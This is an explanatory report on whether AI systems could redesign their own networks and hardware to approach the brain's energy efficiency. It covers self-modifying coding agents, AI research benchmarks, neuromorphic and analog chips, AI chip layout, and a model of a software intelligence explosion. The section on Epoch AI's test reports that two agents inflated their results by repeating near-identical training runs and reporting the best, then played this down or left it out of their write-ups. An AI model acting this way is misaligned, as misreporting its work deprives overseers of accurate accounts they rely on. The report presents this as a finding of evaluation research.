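The same model, Sol, redesigned a smaller network that helps it generate text. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the main model reads its weights from memory once for several tokens instead of once for each, which saves time and energy. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then supervised its training and dealt with hardware failures. This made token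 generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If that meant 15 percent more tokens at the same power, each token would take about 13 percent less energy.

This is the closest published case to the claim that an AI could redesign itself to use less energy, because Sol improved the architecture of a network it depends on. But the main network kept its design, and OpenAI says Sol did the work "within a human-led process". Success is also far from routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed only 25 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

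### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. An agent that can write software can also edit this program. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an idealized program, called a Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

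The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. It keeps weaker agents as well as the best, because a mediocre design sometimes leads to a much better one later. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agents improved their file-editing tools and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them.

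The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the energy per token didn't change. Producing several solutions also takes more tokens than producing one. A better agent could still use less energy per finished task if it needed fewer attempts, but the published scores don't show whether this happened.

People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change them. Researchers at Meta and several universities loosened this restriction in 2026 with hyperagents, which can rewrite the code that produces new versions of themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that hyperagents' score on a programming test rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They did much better than it outside programming, where it scored almost zero without manual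 adjustments. Their score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an established system. The researchers still kept the archive and the overall evolutionary process.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two variations on this method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a task. All of these systems improve how an agent uses a language model, so they help less when the agent already uses its model well.

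### Tests of whether AI can invent training methods

Searches such as ASI-Arch try many changes to a known design and keep those that score well. An AI that redesigned itself many times would eventually need ideas of its own. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test from Epoch AI that measures this ability directly by asking AI agents to match a human invention they have never seen.

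The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest models at the time, had finished training too early to have learned about it. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a method for improving an already trained model, test it and write up the result. Epoch AI then compared the new method's gain over a strong existing method with the gain from SDPO.

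Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous interpretation, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15 percent, and even this seems to have come from methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This would be a serious problem for an AI that redesigned itself without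 supervision, because it could adopt a series of changes that did nothing.

Newer models did better, but probably because their training data included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but the result still fell short of SDPO. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and making one work.

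The test is hard to pass, since SDPO is a published success and most human ideas fail. A human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might well have found nothing either. The test also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other inventions.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, had an agent investigate each one, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as if reviewing for a conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model, additional GPU time and full web access, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

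The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments on their own, but they were poor at deciding which experiments were worth running. Members of the team write on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Neither agent spent half its budget. One stopped seven hours early, although its own automated reviews had never recommended accepting the paper.

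The evidence is limited, since it covers only two papers and the graders were judging work that competed with their own. But the agents' weaknesses matter for redesigning an architecture, because one full-scale training run can use as much energy as thousands of people do in their first 25 years. An AI that kept pursuing a bad idea could waste more energy than its eventual improvements saved.

Other tests suggest that many agents avoid difficult ideas. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) examined 263 attempts to improve the training of AI models. In 54 percent of them, the agent changed only how the training was run, such as by adjusting settings or using more data. The other 46 percent changed how the model learned, such as what counted as an error, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Better agents may be more willing to try such changes, so the difference doesn't prove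 that the changes caused the higher scores. Higher spending didn't guarantee better results, as GPT-5.6 Sol spent far more per task than Claude Opus 5 but scored lower.

In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models competed to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. They made 153 attempts, some of which ran for eight days on eight H200 chips. Prime Intellect likes the task because it gives quick feedback, but is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work for training real models.

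### What AI has improved so far, and at what scale

The published gains fall into three groups, and the evidence is strongest for changes that leave the network's design alone.

| Type of gain | Example | Result | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code for the same network | AlphaEvolve | Gemini's training time 1 percent shorter | Google's own systems |
| Faster code for the same network | GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels | Helped cut serving cost by 20 percent | OpenAI's own systems |
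| Better variant of a known network | GPT-5.6 Sol's draft model | Token generation over 15 percent more efficient | OpenAI's own systems, for the small helper network |
| Better variant of a known network | ASI-Arch | Up to 0.97 points higher on tests, but slower | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Better variant of a known network | Context-First DeltaNet | Higher scores for the same training computation | 1.3 billion parameters |
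| New kind of network | None published | – | – |

AI-designed variants of a main network have mostly been small. A-EVO Lab (2026) notes that public demonstrations of autonomous AI research typically use networks of about 124 million parameters, the size of a language model from 2019, and that success at this scale may not carry over to larger networks. Even a network with 1.3 billion parameters is less than a seven-hundredth the size of one with a trillion. Researchers use small networks because they can afford to train hundreds of them, while few could afford to repeat a full-sized training run even twice.

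The Transformer, which people invented in 2017, was a new kind of network. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. The Transformer replaced that summary with attention. ASI-Arch's designs are much closer to existing networks. The strongest ones combine familiar parts, mainly filters that mix neighbouring tokens and gates that control how much information passes along each path. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of every component, and it attributed 52 percent to human research papers, 38 percent to lessons from earlier experiments and 10 percent to original ideas. It attributed only 7 percent to original ideas in the 105 best designs. These labels are a language model's judgement, but they suggest that originality was not what made the best designs succeed.

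AI companies may have better unpublished results. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This began to change with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). One researcher credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named, though one interviewee had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

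## Brain-like networks and chips, and AI that designs chips

ASI-Arch, OpenAI's Sol and the other AI systems that have improved neural networks all did so for ordinary AI chips. A machine that thinks on 12 watts may need a different kind of chip. The brain is the only working example of such a machine, and researchers disagree about how much of the brain engineers would have to copy.

### Does an efficient machine have to resemble a brain?

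Cannell expects energy limits to push computers towards the brain's design in stages. Fast serial processors reached their limit first, because raising their clock speed further made them too hot. Designers then turned to GPUs, which do many operations in parallel. He thinks GPUs will reach their own limit when the energy per operation stops falling, since they constantly move weights between memory and processor. After that, only chips that place memory beside computation could improve much further. On this view, early human-level AI would run on GPUs and later versions on brain-like chips.

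Cannell also gives an economic reason. GPUs depend on batching, which works only for copies of the same network. A chip that keeps its weights in place doesn't need batching, so it could run many different networks as cheaply as many copies of one.

Stiefel and Coggan think that only biological strategies will close the energy gap, and that engineers may have to build the hardware from organic molecules. Chiel and colleagues, a group that includes Coggan, mention research in this direction, in which small groups of living neurons have learned to play video games. They also call the superintelligence in the forecast *AI 2027* very likely physically impossible on current chips because of its energy use. But their paper relies mainly on Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of the energy needed to simulate a brain in detail. Nothing in physics favours organic molecules as such, and neurons use far more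 energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

Critics of copying the brain argue that evolution produces intricate, thrifty designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work, because an animal that wastes energy may starve. If so, the brain's intricacy is weak evidence that intelligence requires an intricate design. A bird's wing is far more complicated than an aeroplane's, yet aeroplanes fly faster and carry more. Olin-Ammentorp reports that some engineers dismiss copying the brain as "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane". He answers that aeroplanes never replaced carrier pigeons, which delivered small parcels for centuries, and that only drones could take over that job.

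Electricity is also cheap compared with skilled work. An AI that draws 1,000 watts uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its owner would have little reason to reduce its power use to 12 watts.

The flight comparison gives Cannell some support. Gliders have no engine, so their designers save energy by giving them long, narrow wings like an albatross's, but they don't add feathers. A 12-watt AI would be more like a glider than an airliner, and would probably share the features of the brain that follow from the physics of moving information, such as short distances between memory and computation. It might not need electrical pulses or branching neurons.

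Engineers have independently arrived at some of the brain's solutions. To save energy, they reduce the precision of network weights to as few as 4 bits, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found in synapses. Olin-Ammentorp adds that artificial networks tend to have many inactive units, and that both they and brains regulate their activity to keep signals within a useful range.

### How engineers copy the brain's energy savings

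By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a typical neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second through its 6,000 synapses but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. This sparse activity is one of five features of the brain that engineers have tried to reproduce.

| Feature of the brain | Why it saves energy | How engineers copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons are active at once | Silent neurons send no pulses | Networks that use only some of their parameters for each token |
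| Many signals occur only when something changes | A steady scene needs few signals | Cameras that send data only when brightness changes, and event-driven chips |
| Memory sits beside computation | Weights don't have to travel | Chips that store weights next to the arithmetic circuits |
| Arithmetic is analog | One physical process can add many inputs | Arrays that represent weights as electrical conductances |
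| Wiring is three-dimensional | Connections are shorter | Memory stacked on top of processors |

These features can reinforce each other. *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests that sparse activity would produce less heat per unit of volume, which could let engineers stack processors more densely. Its goal for the next 10 to 20 years is a machine that matches today's large AI clusters while using less than one kilowatt. If such a cluster draws 100 megawatts, this requires a 100,000-fold efficiency gain, 500 times what Ho and colleagues think conventional chips can still achieve. Most of that gain would have to come from moving less data and doing fewer operations.

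Most of these features save little on a GPU. Chiel and colleagues say that event-based signals and sparse computation would bring minimal benefit on current AI chips, which suit large, regular blocks of multiplications. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea may succeed mainly because it suits existing chips. An AI that tests new architectures on GPUs is likewise biased toward designs that suit GPUs. For example, Liu and colleagues' 2026 search rejected any network that trained much more slowly than the baseline, a rule that would exclude a brain-like design that ran well only on another kind of chip.

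### Networks that resemble the visual system

Brains may need little data partly because their wiring gives them a head start. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this idea in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025) by leaving out training altogether. They built dozens of networks with random weights, using three basic designs:

- fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer
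- vision transformers, which compare patches of a picture through attention
- convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, much as neurons early in the visual system each respond to a small part of the scene

The networks processed pictures that people and monkeys had seen. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from each network's output, and tested its predictions. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that adding more random features to the last layer helped convolutional networks far more than the other two designs. For one of the monkeys' higher visual areas, some convolutional networks rivalled AlexNet, a well-known network trained on labelled pictures. For people, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual areas but reached only about 70 percent of its performance in higher ones.

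The match became much worse when the researchers removed the step that sets negative numbers to zero. It also became worse when they shuffled the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of neighbouring ones.

Bonner argues in SciTechDaily that starting from the right blueprint could dramatically speed up learning in AI. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it didn't train the networks or measure how much energy training would take. The best untrained network's output was also far worse than AlexNet's for classifying scenes, so a network can resemble the visual system internally and still be bad at recognising what is in a picture.

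*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an automated search to evolve convolutional networks to match brain activity, again with random weights. The resulting networks matched it better than trained image classifiers did. Once trained, the networks optimised for later visual areas also became competitive classifiers.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, shrank a large network trained to predict how neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, respond to a picture. Their preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes how they recorded about 50 neurons in each of 44 sessions with three macaque monkeys, which saw about 78,000 different pictures in total. They used the data to train a group of networks with 60 million parameters, which explained about 60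 percent of the variation in the neurons' responses after correction for noise.

The researchers ran 12 million pictures through the large model and trained a much smaller network to reproduce its predictions, a technique called distillation. They then removed filters that contributed little until accuracy had dropped by about 5 percentage points. The compact models had about 10,000 parameters and still explained 55 percent of the variation.

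Each compact model predicts the responses of only one neuron, while the large model predicts those of all of them. If each of the roughly 2,200 recorded neurons needed its own compact model, together they would have about 22 million parameters, more than a third as many as the large model. The compact models have similar filters in their early layers, so sharing parts would lower this total, but the overall reduction would probably be much smaller than the 5,000-fold reduction for a single neuron.

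The small network also depended on the large one, because it explained only 11 percent of the variation when the researchers trained it directly on the monkeys' data. AI companies similarly use distillation to make small language models from large ones. An AI could shrink itself this way, but someone would first have to train it at full size.

*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* found that a two-layer network can predict the activity of visual neurons in mice and monkeys. The first layer needed only 16 filters, but shrinking the second layer from its 320 filters substantially reduced performance.

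None of these networks has shown general ability. Predicting how one cell responds to a picture is a much narrower task than recognising a friend with a new haircut, an example the neuroscientist Mitya Chklovskii gives in KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*. He says making AI systems smaller will not be enough for them to perform as well as a brain. Still, the experiments show that some early stages of vision can work with surprisingly small networks.

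### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy several of the brain's features. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip, has 120 cores, each with its own memory, that exchange only non-zero messages. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to this chip. Every weight in the model's main tables is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a shared factor, so the chip can add or subtract an input instead of multiplying it. The chip can skip the weights that are zero, which are about 35 percent of the total in these tables. The model uses a fixed-size memory instead of attention.

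Abreu and colleagues estimated the energy use from a preliminary version on a 32-chip system. The results of the comparisons vary widely with the GPU and the task.

| Task, one request at a time | Loihi 2 (millijoules per token) | Comparison system | Comparison system (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 405 | Transformer with 400 million parameters on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU | 719 at best |
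| Writing text | 405 | The same model on an H100 | about 10,000 |
| Reading 16,000 tokens | 3.7 | The same model on an H100 | 0.9 |

The H100 does badly in the second row because generating text for one user leaves most of the chip idle. When it reads a long text, it can process many tokens at once and uses only a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2. The first row is the fairest comparison for a small device, and there Loihi 2 saves a little less than half the energy.

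Part of that saving may come from lower precision and a weaker model. The GPUs used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The model that Abreu and colleagues adapted averaged 39.6 on six language tests. A 500-million-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.1, but needed at least 785 millijoules per token on the Jetson.

*SpikeMLLM* (2026) and *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) both cite larger savings, reporting that a language model of this type on several Loihi 2 chips used as little as a tenth of the energy of small GPUs and ran up to four times as fast. *SpikeMLLM* also cites a 1.5-billion-parameter spiking model, whose units communicate through brief pulses. Running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, it was 19.8 times as energy efficient as a GPU baseline.

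These savings have not carried over to the largest models, partly because of batching. In a full batch on a GPU, Qwen 3 32B uses little more than a third as much energy per token as the model on Loihi 2, although it has 86 times as many parameters.

Capacity is another obstacle. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states that one Loihi 2 chip supports up to 120 million synapses, so a trillion parameters would need more than 8,300 chips. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, has 1,152. China's Darwin Monkey has 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. Running 10^14 synapses on the same hardware would take about two megawatts, 100,000 times what a brain uses.

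An event-driven chip also saves energy only if few enough of its units are active to offset the extra work of routing signals. Suppose an ordinary chip performs every multiplication, while an event-driven chip performs only those that involve active units but uses four times as much energy for each. The event-driven chip needs a fifth of the energy if 5 percent of the units are active, but saves nothing if 25 percent are. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the savings are most reliable for always-on sensors, which have little to process most of the time. *NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that wider use will require algorithms designed for such chips from the start.

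IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside computation but doesn't rely on spikes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100 in image recognition. IBM researchers have since built a rack of 288 NorthPole cards for language models, which they describe in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025). It draws 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. If each copy serves 28 users and produces a token for each of them every 2.8 milliseconds, the energy per token is:

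30,000 watts ÷ (3 × 28 ÷ 0.0028 tokens per second) = 1 joule

That is more than six times what the much larger Qwen model used in a full batch, though the Qwen figure leaves out the rest of the server. NorthPole's advantage is that each user gets about 360 tokens a second. The chip is made with an older manufacturing process than the H100, so a version made with a newer one would probably be more efficient.

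### Analog chips that compute in memory

An analog chip can multiply a whole table of weights by a list of inputs in one step. It stores each weight as a conductance, which is a measure of how easily current flows through a device, and applies each input as a voltage:

current = (conductance 1 × voltage 1) + (conductance 2 × voltage 2) + ...

Two devices with conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts produce currents of 0.2 and 0.6 microamps. If they share a wire, the currents add up to 0.8 microamps without a separate adding circuit and without moving the weights out of the array.

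IBM's Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues demonstrated such a chip in 2023. Five of the chips held the 45 million weights of a speech-recognition network and performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Digital chips have since reached similar efficiency. The specifications of a Rubin site imply 14 trillion operations per joule for 4-bit numbers.

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Nathan Leroux and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest energy saving for a language model. The design stores keys and values as electric charge and compares them with a query inside the memory. In simulations with a model comparable to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, attention used up to 10,000 times less energy than on GPUs.

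The figure covers only attention, so a whole model could save no more than attention's share of its energy use. More generally, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* notes that when an analog array handles only part of a model, the digital parts and the circuits that convert between analog and digital signals can use most of the energy. Olin-Ammentorp therefore lists avoiding these conversions among the best uses of ideas from the brain, along with learning on the chip itself and placing cheap memory beside computation.

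Noise is the other main difficulty. A conductance can drift or differ slightly from its intended value, and these errors can build up over many layers. *Analog Foundation Models* (Julian Büchel and colleagues, 2025) trained existing language models with up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate this noise. Under simulated analog noise, the models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. The accuracy problem may therefore be solvable, but the experiment didn't measure how much energy a real chip would use to run models of that size.

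### What AI does in chip design

AI could also help build better hardware. Engineers describe in code what a chip should do, and software turns the code into logic gates. Other software places and connects the gates and memory blocks. Throughout the process, engineers verify that the design does what it should. AI tools now assist with all of these tasks.

NVIDIA's *PrefixRL* (Rajarshi Roy and colleagues, 2021) learned by trial and error to arrange the gates in an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. Its 64-bit adder took up 25 percent less area than one from a commercial tool and was just as fast. The GPU generation that includes the H100 has nearly 13,000 circuits designed with this kind of AI. AlphaEvolve later simplified an arithmetic circuit for a Google chip.

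AI saves even more time on repetitive work. Chip designers build circuits from a library of standard cells, small groups of transistors that they must redraw for each new manufacturing process. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2026 that redrawing 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI program now does it overnight on one GPU.

Other tools adjust the settings of the design software. Synopsys, which sells such software, said in 2023 that customers had used its DSO.ai tool for 100 commercial chips and that it had cut power use by up to 25 percent. This saving is useful but smaller than a typical year's improvement in AI hardware.

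Language models can write the code that describes a chip. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Nathaniel Pinckney and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 783 chip design and verification tasks. The best model solved no more than 34 percent of the code-writing tasks on its first try. Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is almost certainly out of date.

*Design Conductor* (2026), from the startup Verkor, reports that an AI agent designed a complete processor in 12 hours. Starting from a 219-word description, the agent wrote the code, tested it, corrected its mistakes and produced a layout for a chip that would run at 1.48 gigahertz. The processor is simple, roughly as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Its layout is based on a research model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could produce it as it stands. Still, the agent completed nearly every design step without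 human help, while earlier AI tools handled one step each.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known AI layout tool is Google's AlphaChip. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues introduced its method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). The program places a chip's large blocks one at a time, then receives a score that penalises long wires, crowded wiring and overfull areas. It learns from these scores and can train on earlier chips before starting a new one. The paper reported that the program took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months.

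Other chip designers doubted this. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt unpublished parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs. In many of the tests, it did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer that make the design worse. Igor Markov, an engineer at Synopsys, argued that the original paper left out details and comparisons that readers needed to judge it.

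Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated and let it stand with an addendum. Google says it has used AlphaChip to lay out blocks in several generations of its AI chips, with wires 3.2 to 6.2 percent shorter than in human layouts.

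Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works in practice, but not that it beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't test it on Google's private designs. The dispute makes little difference to the energy claim, because making wires 6.2 percent shorter can't cut a chip's energy use by more than about 6 percent. An AI could save far more energy by choosing a different kind of chip, such as one that keeps every weight in place, than by improving the layout of an ordinary one.

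Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to use AI to design chips for training better AI, which is the hardware version of the claim about self-improvement.

### From a finished design to a working chip

A program can run as soon as an AI finishes writing it, but a chip has to be manufactured first. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates that project a circuit onto silicon. It then builds the chip in many layers, each taking several steps. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that this takes about 12 weeks, or up to 20 for advanced chips. Packaging and testing take about six more weeks, so an advanced chip can take half a year even if its design were instant.

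Many chips also need a second attempt. In a 2024 industry survey for Siemens, which sells verification software, only 14 percent of projects produced a chip that worked as intended the first time. AI could reduce the number of mistakes, but any remaining mistake that requires new masks can add months.

Software searches are much faster. ASI-Arch's experiments took about 11 GPU-hours each, so 100 GPUs could run about 39,000 of them in the 26 weeks it can take to make one advanced chip.

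Going from 1,000 watts to below 12 takes six or seven halvings. If each one needed a new chip, manufacturing alone would take at least three years. Fewer generations with larger gains would take less time, but the AI would still have to wait for each chip to be manufactured.

Simulation can remove some of the delay. It predicts the speed and energy use of ordinary digital chips fairly well, so an AI could start on the next design while the factory was still making the last one. Analog chips are harder to simulate accurately because small differences between devices affect the results. A chip made of new materials would take even longer, since engineers would first have to develop a way to manufacture it.

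Some designs need less time in the factory. Taalas, whose chips have a model's weights fixed in their circuits, says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months because it changes only two layers of a standard chip. Engineers can load a new circuit onto an FPGA in minutes without making a new chip, but an FPGA usually uses several times as much energy as a chip made for one purpose. An AI could test a series of designs on FPGAs and send only the best one to a factory.

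## Whether repeated redesign would go far beyond the brain

An AI could redesign its own network many times while it waited for one new chip, and each redesign might make it better at finding the next one. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. The loop is also limited by how much more efficient software can become.

### The feedback loop

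Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, models repeated redesign with a fixed number of chips. The model starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. Better software then lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further.

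Forethought counts software as having doubled when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI at once. It converts gains in ability or speed into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. The most important number in the model is r:

r = doublings of software per doubling of total research effort

If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next improvement comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky's k plays a similar role, but researchers can at least try to estimate r from past progress. The formula for the time each doubling takes is:

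next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1 ÷ r − 1))

Here p describes how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Forethought's middle estimate is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 23 percent. The gain is small because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips.

Forethought assumes that software now doubles every three months and that the switch to AI researchers makes progress about eight times as fast. At that speed, the first doubling takes 11 days. The table shows two runs from that point, one with r = 2 and one with r = 0.5.

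| | r = 2 (speeds up) | r = 0.5 (fades) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 11 days | 11 days |
| Tenth doubling | 4.5 days | 74 days |
| Twentieth doubling | 1.6 days | 593 days |
| Total for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 75 days | 346 days |
| Total for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 101 days | 8.5 years |

Even the fading run improves software 1,000-fold in less than a year, because it starts so fast. By the eleventh doubling, it has slowed to today's pace. Early progress therefore depends heavily on the size of the first speed-up, and later progress depends on r.

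If every doubling came as extra copies of the AI, each doubling would halve the power per copy, and seven doublings would take a 1,000-watt AI below 12 watts. That would take two months in the first run and a little over five in the second. But some of the doublings would make the AI smarter or faster instead, which doesn't reduce its power use.

Neither run includes a limit on how far software can improve. Forethought adds one by lowering r a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, Forethought's middle estimate, progress speeds up for only the first sixth of the way to the limit and then slows down. Forethought gives a 60 percent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

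### Where the estimate of r comes from

Forethought started from historical data on image recognition and then made five adjustments.

| Step | r after this step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 | Historical data |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 | Judgement, drawing on small experiments and studies of human productivity |
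| Gains made after the main training, such as better tools and prompts | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 | Two measured rates of progress |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | Judgement, using the estimated distance to the ceiling |

Both measured rates in the fifth row are for image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which looked only at the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought multiplied r by 9/16 to allow for the difference.

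The adjustments nearly triple the measured value and then cut the result by 70 percent. A small change in any of them could move r across 1, and Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The historical data therefore can't show whether the loop would speed up.

### Twelve orders of magnitude of room

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

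In this estimate, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, uses 10^24 FLOP to learn what an adult knows. Forethought then assumes that the jump from GPT-4 to a "GPT-6" model would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which means training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the brain would be five orders of magnitude more efficient at learning.

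The rest of the room lies beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a machine might learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Training on far more examples for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
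| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share information directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the five orders of magnitude between the model and the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

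Only the first row in the table has much measurement behind it. Experiments suggest that a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but, at one experience per second for 30 years, takes in only about 10^9 experiences. If synapses count as parameters and experiences as tokens, that is two million times fewer than the rule requires. But the rule comes from networks that learn from text, and nobody knows whether it applies to brains. Forethought says the other six rows are informed guesses. The starting figure of 10^24 is also uncertain by two orders of magnitude in either direction, based on Carlsmith's range for the brain.

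The assumed 10^29 FLOP looks much too high for 2026. Ostrovsky puts a recent large training run at about 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but it doesn't normally publish how much computation its training runs use. At Sharma's one trillion operations per joule, a run of 10^29 FLOP would use about 28,000 GWh. Finishing it in three months would take nearly 13 gigawatts, about the output of 13 large power stations.

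Using 10^26 instead of 10^29 shrinks the gap between machine and brain from five orders of magnitude to two, and lowers the total to between 6 and 12. This still assumes that a 2026 model can do everything an educated adult can. If it can't, a machine that could would probably need more training, which would widen the gap.

A more serious difficulty for the energy claim is that Davidson and Houlden mean their 4 to 10 orders of magnitude as room to make an AI more capable with the same computation. They don't mean that an equally capable AI could run on a ten-billionth of the computation. As Forethought notes, no software will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. An AI that tried to get down to 12 watts would be trying to use less computation, where there is less room for improvement.

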